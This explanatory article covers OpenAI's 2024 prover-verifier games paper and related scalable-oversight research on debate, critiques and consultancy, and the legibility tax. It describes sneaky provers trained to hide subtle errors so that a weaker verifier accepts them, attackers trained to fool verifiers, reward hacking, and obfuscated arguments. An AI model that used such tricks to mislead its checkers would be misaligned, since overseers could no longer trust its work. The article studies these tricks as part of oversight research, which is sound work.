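# OpenAI's 2024 paper on prover-verifier games and the end of its Superalignment team

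## From AI debate to prover-verifier games

In July 2024 OpenAI published a method for making an AI model's reasoning easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a much weaker model could check. They found that people with limited time could also check these solutions better, but the strong model solved fewer problems than one trained only to give correct answers.

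### Judging work one could not do oneself

A large language model (the "LLM" of the title) is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write essays, code and proofs. It tends to do better on hard questions if it first writes out its steps, called its chain of thought. Developers improve the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. For arithmetic, a short program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with an answer key. Most tasks have no answer key, so companies pay people to rate answers and train a second model to predict the ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

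RLHF trains a model to produce what raters approve of, and raters make mistakes. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that where raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Jan Leike, who later co-wrote the prover-verifier paper, illustrated the problem with a graph in his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. One line shows the difficulty of the tasks that AI can do, which rises over time, and the other shows the hardest task that people can reliably evaluate, which stays roughly flat. Leike expected RLHF to start failing somewhere around the point where the lines cross.

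Scalable oversight methods help people judge the work of AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. Many of these methods rely on the hope that checking work is easier than producing it. A buyer can choose between two smartphones without being able to build either, and a programmer can confirm a bug that someone points out much faster than find it. Leike named some exceptions. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a given scribble is your signature. An important claim in the talk was that academic research, including research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), is easier to check than to produce.

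### Debaters, critics and provers

The line of work that led to the 2024 paper began with debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed setting two AI agents against each other. Both see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

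The judge doesn't need to know the answer beforehand. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

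They supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation it takes to solve problems. In the analogy, a judge that can run only fast (polynomial-time) algorithms takes the person's place. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. With one adviser who provides an answer and evidence, it can solve those in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can solve everything in PSPACE, which theorists believe is far larger than NP.

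For example, suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes lie below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with smaller and smaller ranges, and after a manageable number of rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The only experiment in the 2018 paper was much simpler. Two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

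No one knew whether any of this would work with people. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and five co-authors asked whether the central claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can accurately judge a debate when the debaters are better at persuasion than they are.

A critique is roughly a debate with a single move, in which a model points out what is wrong with a model's answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also seemed to detect flaws that they left out of their critiques, and this gap did not clearly shrink with model size.

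In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied critiques to computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and trained a critic, CriticGPT, on the contractors' ratings of its reviews. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

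With critiques, a model writes a summary or program without having to make it easy to check, and a separate critic helps evaluate the result. In a prover-verifier game, the model that writes the answer is responsible for making it easy to check.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a weak but honest verifier. It used neural networks for both roles and let them learn a form of proof together. The verifier's goal is to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover's is to get a "yes" whether or not that is the right answer. The prover therefore helps when the right answer is yes and deceives when it is no, so the verifier does well only if it learns to rely on what it can check itself.

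The outcome of the game depends heavily on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues proved that if the prover does, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier would use any information against it. They called this failure "flood-the-zone". If the verifier commits first and sees the particular problems only afterwards, the game's stable outcomes are exactly those in which the right prover can convince the verifier of any truth and no prover can convince it of a falsehood. Kirchner and colleagues built on the version in which the verifier commits first.

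The 2021 experiments used toy problems. In one, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in a ten-by-ten image. It could see only part of the image, and the prover directed it to a location. To test whether the verifier had learned to check claims or only to recognise some habit that gave the prover away, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also searched directly for messages that would fool it. The verifier scored at least 0.99 at resisting false claims, while one trained with an always-cooperative prover scored zero.

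### Where the 2024 paper belongs

Kirchner and colleagues moved this game from coloured squares to language models and school mathematics. Their verifier reads a written solution and scores how likely it is to be correct, instead of answering the question itself. Depending on its instructions, one model plays either a helpful prover, which tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions, or a sneaky prover, which tries to convince it with incorrect ones.

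That resembles a debate with one turn each, as Kirchner and colleagues note. But their judge sees only one solution at a time and does not know which instruction the prover had, so they consider their set-up closer to what debate researchers call consultancy, in which a single adviser, who is right half the time, argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Debate theorists seem to agree. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) group the paper with work on single-prover interactive proofs.

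Two more differences affect what the results can show. In most debate experiments, the judge lacks access to something, usually a story that the debaters have read. The 2024 verifier sees the whole problem but lacks ability, because it is a far smaller model than the prover. This is much closer to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for. The second difference makes the setup less like that situation, because training needs problems with known right answers to determine which solutions earn the helpful prover's reward, and oversight is least urgent where such answers exist. Kirchner and colleagues expected their method to be less relevant where these answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They hoped that legibility learned on problems with known answers would carry over to problems without them, but they did not test this.

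### What people had managed with debate

Earlier evidence on human judges was mixed, and nearly all of it came from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them old science-fiction stories.

The first results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues followed up their *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) with *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). For the second paper, they hired professional writers to attack existing arguments for a right and a wrong answer, and kept the best 16 of 32 judges. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could look at the passage. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% when counter-arguments were added. These differences were not statistically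 significant, and they gave no support to the idea that debate helps.

Michael and colleagues got a different result by changing the design. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. This time the judge could not read the story, only short verified quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were only about two thirds as long as the consultancies. With GPT-4 as the debater, debate no longer had an advantage. Michael and colleagues thought that the model might not yet argue, or deceive, well enough.

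Within a few months, machine debaters did better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had GPT-4-Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument and keep the most persuasive. Human judges, who again couldn't read the story, were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Language models acting as judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time.

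Differences in experimental design could explain much of the disagreement among debate studies, so the positive results available by 2024 did not settle whether debate works. The judges who gained from debate had no other way to learn what was in the story, whereas the judges in Parrish and colleagues' study could check the text themselves. The positive results therefore show that two opposed advocates can pass hidden information to a judge fairly reliably. They are much weaker evidence about whether debate helps a judge who has all the information but cannot follow the reasoning.

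The game also resembles consultancy, which did worse than debate. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because practice helped the consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Training a lone prover to convince a verifier seems likely to cause the same decline, though the answer key should prevent it. Unlike in consultancy, Kirchner and colleagues reward the helpful prover for being convincing only when it is also correct, and they train each new verifier on deceptions from earlier rounds.

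### Debate since then

Research on debate has meanwhile continued separately, and much of the theory concerns one obstacle. In the prime-counting game, Bob always knows which half of the range to point at. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described what happens when he doesn't, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into a great many plausible steps. The argument must contain a flaw, but the honest debater can't find it in a reasonable time and so can't show it to the judge. The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either.

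Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found protocols in which an honest debater with modest computing power can beat a dishonest one with vastly more, though only for a limited class of problems. Prover-estimator debate goes further. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it in these steps:

1. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims.
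2. The estimator, a rival model of similar strength, does not have to find the flaw. It only gives each subclaim a probability.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or right.
4. The two repeat the exercise on that subclaim. A human judge checks that the estimates are consistent from round to round, and rules directly on the last claim.

If a prover hides a flaw in its argument that it cannot locate itself, it also cannot predict where the estimator has gone wrong. Its guesses are no better than coin flips, so lying gains it almost nothing on average. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Even without stability, a dishonest prover has nothing to gain.

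Beth Barnes, replying to the post, praised the technical work but called the title of the full paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), "a bit misleading". Barnes thought the result should not much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts, and Irving agreed. Barnes also doubted that the protocol handles the examples in the original post. Barnes reads the stability condition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. If that reading is correct, the condition would exclude most written solutions to mathematics problems, including the kind the 2024 provers produce.

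Li and colleagues have since made the condition part of the rules. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim when at most half do, she must be misreporting at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one random paper from those she says are in favour. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, Bob can win by objecting that such an argument is too fragile. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do better on these problems as long as it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers queries, so debate still can't settle fragile arguments.

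Researchers have also begun to use debate for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues had one model propose a solution, a second criticise it and the first reply before an AI judge gave a verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) credits this work with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task.

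Carro and colleagues' own experiment bears more directly on the 2024 paper, because its judges lacked expertise and no text was hidden from them. Across their experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, and by design about half started from a false belief. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The AI judges started much higher, so they had less to gain. Even so, people and weak models responded differently to the same kind of help, which matters for a method that uses a weak model as a stand-in for a human reader.

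## How the training game works

A weak model can stand in for a human reader only if "easy to check" has a definite meaning for that model. Kirchner and colleagues start with a definition and a theorem, then train their models with a procedure that departs from the theorem in several ways.

### Completeness and soundness

Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, for a solution z to a problem x with a known answer. "Correct" refers only to the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning still counts. If h(x) is the helpful prover's solution, that prover is checkable when two conditions hold:

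- Completeness: for every x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every prover p from the same model family, if p(x) is incorrect, then v(x, p(x)) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues deliberately restrict the game to one model family because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training. The verifier therefore only has to be robust to provers of that kind.

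Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness mixes correctness with checkability. A model that gets some problems wrong fails the definition even if its correct solutions are checkable. Kim and Lee would require only that the verifier accept the correct solutions. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues apply a looser standard in their 2024 experiments. They look for a prover that is usually right, a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions, and few false acceptances under a limited amount of attack.

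### The theorem and what it assumes

In the game, the verifier, which commits first, pays a penalty whenever its score differs from the truth, averaged over helpful and sneaky solutions in equal parts. The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the verifier's score v and on q, which is 1 if the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem assumes that:

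- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any two scores, so fitting the role always pays more than not fitting it
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one pays more.

In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover plays its best reply. Given how the prover would respond, the verifier could not do better by committing to a different strategy. According to Theorem 1, a verifier and its two provers form such an equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

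To prove this, suppose both conditions hold. The helpful prover already gets the highest possible reward, r(1, 1). The sneaky prover gets r(0, 1), since the verifier scores every incorrect solution 0, and switching to a correct solution would reduce its reward. The verifier makes no mistakes. No player can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium.

Now suppose the players are at an equilibrium and the verifier's loss is zero. The helpful prover must solve every problem correctly, because otherwise it could gain by switching to a correct solution. The verifier must give those solutions full marks, or its loss would not be zero. Every incorrect solution must score 0, because the sneaky prover could gain by switching to any that scored higher. So both conditions hold.

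The second half of the proof assumes zero loss without justifying it. Kim and Lee, who adapt the proof for their own game, justify it by noting that a perfect classifier reaches zero loss. But a perfect classifier is guaranteed to be available only if the verifier can be any function. Such a verifier wouldn't have to read the reasoning, because it could solve the problem itself and compare answers. Kirchner and colleagues, however, are interested in a verifier that can't solve the problems unaided. If every available verifier makes some mistakes, the least bad one can still be part of an equilibrium, and then completeness or soundness fails. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a weak verifier is enough. Anil and colleagues were more open about this in 2021, when they listed the existence of a complete and sound verifier among their assumptions.

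The proof also assumes that provers can output any solution to any problem. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't fit this assumption, and that training neural networks isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, criticise the protocol for allowing only one message, from the prover to the verifier, before the verifier decides. In theory, this limits the pair to problems in NP, while a longer exchange can reach PSPACE. In one of their toy tasks, the verifier has to decide whether two networks of points and links have the same structure. A good method is to pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other, but the verifier can't do this without sending messages.

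They also argue that once the verifier is allowed some errors, being an equilibrium is no longer necessary or sufficient for a protocol to be valid. This is partly because the verifier minimises its average loss, whereas soundness concerns the worst case. If one kind of problem is very common, the verifier may do best by getting that kind right and accepting falsehoods elsewhere. Their argument is about the 2021 version of the game, but the 2024 verifier also minimises an average loss.

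Hammond and Adam-Day's alternative uses several messages and a worst-case loss. They tested it on judging whether Python programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained alone, and their own multi-message protocols gained the most, around 11%. These results give the objection some practical support, though the prover here argues about existing code rather than writing a legible solution of its own. Kirchner and colleagues seem to accept the general point, since they compare their set-up to the complexity class NP and suggest longer exchanges as future work.

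### One round of training

Both players come from the GPT-4 family and had light fine-tuning on mathematical text, including human-written derivations. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they differ by about three orders of magnitude in pretraining compute (the computing power used for their initial training). Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems from an existing dataset and added 100,000 synthetic ones from ChatGPT so that a shortage of data would not limit training. They split the whole set in half so that the prover and verifier never train on the same problem.

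Each round of checkability training then goes as follows:

1. The verifier starts again from its original weights. It learns to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using samples from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. Each source contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. In round 0 there are no earlier provers, so the verifier sees only the untrained prover's ordinary mistakes.
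2. The prover also starts again from its original weights. It gets a problem and a random role, writes a batch of solutions, and learns from their rewards by reinforcement learning. The sneaky instructions announce a "dishonest mode" and ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid.
3. The new prover's solutions replace some of the older ones in the verifier's data, and the next round begins.

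Only this mixture of data changes between rounds. The amount of verifier training stays the same, so if a later verifier is harder to fool, the examples must be the reason.

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. Its score V can now be any number, and training minimises

Loss = −E[log σ(s · (V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)))] + λ · E[V(x, z)²]

Here E is an average over the training data, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and s is 1 if only z₁ is correct, −1 if only z₂ is, and 0 otherwise. If the correct solution scores 2 and the incorrect one scores 0, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If the scores are reversed, it adds about 2.13. The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, and minimising that version would train the verifier to score wrong solutions higher than correct ones. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, and *Jackpot!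 Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the standard form of this comparison loss with the minus sign.

The term with λ keeps the scores near zero. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, comparisons of this kind depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a problem would not affect them. Kirchner and colleagues found that an ordinary classification loss led to much the same training behaviour and chose the pairwise version for engineering convenience.

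### A reward that breaks the theorem's rules

The prover's main reward is called signed relative convincingness. The procedure compares each solution's score with the average for its batch, which contains solutions to one problem in one role. A solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gets the difference as a reward if it fits the role, or as a penalty if it doesn't.

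Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions that score 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5. The last column of the table shows an alternative, the correctness-gated reward, which gives solutions that fit the prover's role their plain verifier score and all others −2.

| Final answer | Verifier score | Centred score | Signed relative reward | Correctness-gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
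| Right | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |

Under the signed relative reward, the right answer that scored 0 earns −1, while the wrong answer that scored 1 earns −0.5. A correct but unconvincing solution can therefore earn less than an incorrect but fairly convincing one, which the theorem's first assumption forbids. A wrong answer that scored more than one point above the average would earn less than −1, which limits the violation. Kirchner and colleagues accept the violation because training worked better with this reward.

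The correctness-gated reward satisfies the assumption as long as −2 is lower than any score the verifier gives, but it performed worse. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but took longer to make them convincing. The number of steps it needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles drifted into different styles. If most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are incorrect, a verifier can then do well by recognising the style without checking any mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. With the correctness-gated reward, the model could tell the roles apart throughout training. With the signed relative reward, it could tell them apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but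 its guesses were close to chance throughout the last round.

A likely reason is that the gated reward lets the sneaky prover avoid the −2 penalty with any wrong answer, however odd it looks, while the signed relative reward gives it at most −1 for a wrong answer that fails to convince. The evidence for the style explanation is only suggestive, because the roles also separated early under the reward that worked, and no experiment removed the difference in style to see whether training recovered. Kirchner and colleagues add that they may not have found the best settings for the gated reward, or that it may need more rounds.

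### How the players changed over the rounds

With the signed relative reward, both roles became more convincing within each round. In early rounds, the sneaky prover soon wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, which ended the round. This took longer in later rounds. OpenAI says this is because each successful trick goes into the next verifier's training data and stops working, so the prover has to find another.

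An example in the announcement illustrates the change. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from round 1 is correct until it gives 5 times 9 as 36. In round 3 the multiplication is correct, but the solution makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so it gives her father's age as 75 instead of 45. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 grade sneaky solutions piece by piece, the worst piece stayed very poor from round to round while the average improved, which means the flaws remained but took up less of the solution.

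The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, although its accuracy dipped towards the end of each one. Kirchner and colleagues think this may be because the two roles share one set of weights, so training the model to give wrong answers in one role also makes it less accurate in the other.

Kim and Lee saw a similar dip when they reran the game on small open models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. By round 4 their sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores, and they stopped there. The replication is loose because they changed several details to speed up training, including giving the sneaky prover the right answer, but it suggests that the basic pattern isn't unique to OpenAI's models.

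The outcome of training depends heavily on the verifier's size. Training followed the same pattern for verifiers with between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's pretraining compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and the prover's text became incoherent. When asked for the age of Shawna's father, one prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful notations" and then answered 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover trained with it was accurate but hard to follow.

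Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that bad settings caused both failures, since they tuned the data mixture only for the 1/1,000 verifier and reused it for the others. But they also see reasons for the failures that don't depend on the settings. A verifier can be too weak to check anything, and if it is very similar to the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily predict its mistakes. If the lower limit is real, a verifier of fixed size would stop being useful as provers grow, and developers would have to keep training larger ones. That would be a problem for a method meant to help human readers, who can't be scaled up in the same way.

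### Attacks on the finished verifiers

The sneaky prover's growing difficulty in fooling the verifier could have been a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful prover. So Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers solely to fool a finished verifier. One used the signed relative reward, another the correctness-gated reward, and a third was rewarded only for a high score, whether its answers were right or wrong.

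The attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were more resistant. A verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute resisted all three attackers from round 1 onwards, throughout the 8,000 training steps that the attacks ran. Against a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute, the signed relative and score-only attackers kept finding exploits until round 4. These results are good evidence that the improvement wasn't only an effect of shared weights, but much weaker evidence of soundness, which covers every prover in the family. A longer attack might have succeeded, and Kirchner and colleagues did not try attacks that use the verifier's internal workings.

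OpenAI's researchers also ran a best-of-n test. They took n solutions to a problem from the current helpful prover, half of them correct, and checked whether the solution the verifier scored highest was correct. A large n makes the test harder because the verifier has more chances to give a high score to an unusual wrong solution. Later pairs of prover and verifier did better. Both players changed from round to round, so the test can't show whether the improvement came from a better verifier or clearer solutions, but checkability depends on both anyway.

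Another experiment dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. Ordinary RLHF has the same structure and is prone to reward hacking. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), for example, a small verifier that had done well on fixed tests began to give misleading rewards after about 450 iterations of training on mathematics. The model's accuracy eventually collapsed.

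Kirchner and colleagues deliberately let this happen, training the prover in each round until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. They then added solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's training data. The collapse generally came later in later rounds, although the 1/1,000 verifier sometimes got worse. Among verifiers up to 1/100 of the prover's compute, the larger ones needed fewer rounds to withstand the prover for 8,000 steps. A verifier can therefore become more robust by training on a prover's failures, even if nobody tells the prover to deceive it. When Kirchner and colleagues tested these verifiers against the signed relative and correctness-gated attackers, however, resistance rose over the rounds in only some cases.

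## What the human tests showed and what legibility cost

A verifier that resists attack helps with oversight only if people also find the solutions easier to check. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 paid reviewers 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct.

### The main study

The reviewers saw solutions from the starting model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from a correctness-only baseline, the same prover trained only to reach the right final answer. The baseline's solutions came from steps 3,000 and 7,000 of its training.

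For each test problem, Kirchner and colleagues looked for one solution with a right answer and one with a wrong answer from each model. In every round, they dropped about a third of the problems because the 128 samples had only right answers or only wrong ones. Each reviewer got equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would give a score of about 50%.

In one example task, a pink frog, a blue beetle and a green toad each weigh 50 pounds. The frog is 10 pounds lighter than a yellow snake and 20 pounds heavier than a red bird. The reviewer has to check a solution that gives the total weight of all five animals and their 20-pound container as 260 pounds. The answer is correct, although the solution says at one point that the frog is a toad. The instructions told reviewers to overlook clumsy language, work without scratch paper or a calculator, and guess if time ran out.

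Nobody told the reviewers whether their judgements were right, and their pay did not depend on accuracy. Each worked for at most four hours, which limited the effects of practice and tiredness. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four people whose results looked like guessing. They collected 15,983 judgements, more than 200 per reviewer.

Dropping the one-sided problems may have affected the comparison. If the filter was applied separately to each model, it removed more easy problems for the more accurate models, so reviewers saw their work on harder problems. This would make the baseline look less legible than it was. It would also make any improvement in the helpful prover's later rounds more impressive.

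Reviewers had to judge the whole solution, but Kirchner and colleagues define a correct solution by its final answer. So a reviewer who rejected a right answer because the reasoning was nonsense would apparently count as mistaken. The baseline's solutions gave reviewers plenty of reasons to do that.

### What reviewers could check

Reviewers could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. That model had learned from human-written derivations. Reviewers were slower and less accurate when judging the baseline's solutions. These grew longer during training because the baseline began to solve each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. Legibility (how well people can tell whether a solution is correct by reading it) fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where readers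 most need to notice mistakes.

OpenAI said reviewers made "nearly twice as many errors" with more optimised solutions as with less optimised ones. Its announcement does not give the underlying error rates.

With the helpful prover, reviewers became faster and more accurate from round to round. The final prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were about as legible. They were more legible than those of the baseline and the prover's own earlier versions, so the word "improve" in the paper's title is accurate for those comparisons but not for the starting model. Checkability training seems to have prevented a loss of legibility while accuracy rose, which is useful, but it did not make mathematics easier to follow than a human-like style already made it.

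### The weaker evidence on sneaky solutions

According to the paper's abstract, people also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This would mean that tricks that fool a small verifier also fool people. But the evidence comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues themselves call potentially flawed.

The pilot had 10 reviewers, who got one minute per solution instead of 45 seconds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, starting with round 0, so any change between rounds could also be an effect of time. Improvement with practice would make the pilot understate how much harder the later solutions were to judge, while fatigue or boredom would lower accuracy even if the solutions stayed equally hard. Reviewers still caught a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions.

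The same pilot found no significant change in human accuracy when the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. The main study did not repeat either test. Its wrong solutions were the helpful prover's mistakes, not attempts to deceive. The paper therefore provides decent evidence that people could check an honest prover's work but only weak evidence about how they would do against a dishonest one, and scalable oversight has to deal with both.

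### How large the legibility tax was

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the baseline. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, borrowing from Leike's post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). An alignment tax is any extra burden of aligning an AI system, such as development work, delay before release, or worse performance than an unaligned model would have. The legibility tax is a loss of performance, measured as the drop in accuracy from the correctness-only baseline when a model is also trained to be legible.

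Kim and Lee put the 2024 result at 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the baseline, which was trained for correctness alone. OpenAI says its method achieved half of the baseline's improvement. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems, so the baseline gained 40 percentage points and the helpful prover gained 20.

Leike preferred to measure a performance tax by the extra computing power that a model needs, when it is used, to make up the loss. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Suppose the helpful prover solves each problem with a probability of 60%, its attempts are independent, and something always picks a right answer when there is one. Two attempts then succeed with probability

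1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

which is more than the baseline's 80%. The tax is therefore at most 100%. It would be only 40% if the second attempt were made just for the 40% of problems where the first one failed.

These assumptions are generous. A third of the problems had only right or only wrong answers in 128 samples, which would almost never happen if every attempt had the same 60% chance of being right. If the prover could never solve a fifth of the problems, no number of attempts would get it above 80%. The selector would also make mistakes, although checkability training does produce a verifier that could do the selecting.

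Whether a tax of this size matters depends on the use. Leike wrote in his post that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. He thought it would matter less for automated alignment research, because AI systems that work on the alignment problem don't have to compete in a market. Suppose this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a developer could still afford. Leike thought that even a hundredfold tax might be acceptable in some cases, provided that it didn't compound from one generation of systems to the next. But extra computing power only helps if it can recover the lost accuracy, and it can't do that for research questions that a legible model fails to answer in any number of attempts.

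### Whether the tax had to be paid

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that their estimate is too pessimistic. Their prover worked out its answer in the same text that the verifier read, so any demand for clarity also restricted its reasoning. A person who had to write a clean proof from the first line, with no rough work, would probably solve fewer problems too.

The size of the legibility tax also depends on the choice of baseline. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped training the baseline earlier, when it was less accurate and more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. By 8,000 steps its solutions had become so long that they hit the length limit, and its accuracy dropped sharply. The 7,000-step solutions that reviewers found so hard therefore came from a model within 1,000 steps of that drop. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting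 model's style might have preserved some legibility without any verifier. All the methods in the paper used the same small penalty, so the experiments don't show how well this would work.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from sharing weights with the sneaky prover rather than from legibility. Kirchner and colleagues took the solutions for the human study from the end of each round, just after accuracy dipped.

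These results don't show that the legibility tax would disappear under better conditions. They all come from one dataset of fairly easy problems with standard solutions. On harder problems, a clear explanation might differ much more from how a model finds the answer, and the tax could be larger.

### Rewriting a finished solution

Kirchner and colleagues proposed a way around the legibility tax. One model would reason without having to be readable, and a second would turn the result into a justification that people can read. Kim and Lee built a version of this in 2026. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution and is rewarded for keeping the same final answer and for convincing a small verifier when that answer is right. In its sneaky role, the translator starts with the right answer and has to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

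On 1,024 test problems, 57.0% of the solver's solutions were right before translation and 56.9% were right after it. A prover trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game was right only 22.3% of the time.

| Experiment | Starting model | Ordinary game | Correctness-only training | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | about 40% | about 60% | about 80% | about half |
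| Kim and Lee | 9.6% | 22.3% | 57.0% | 27% |

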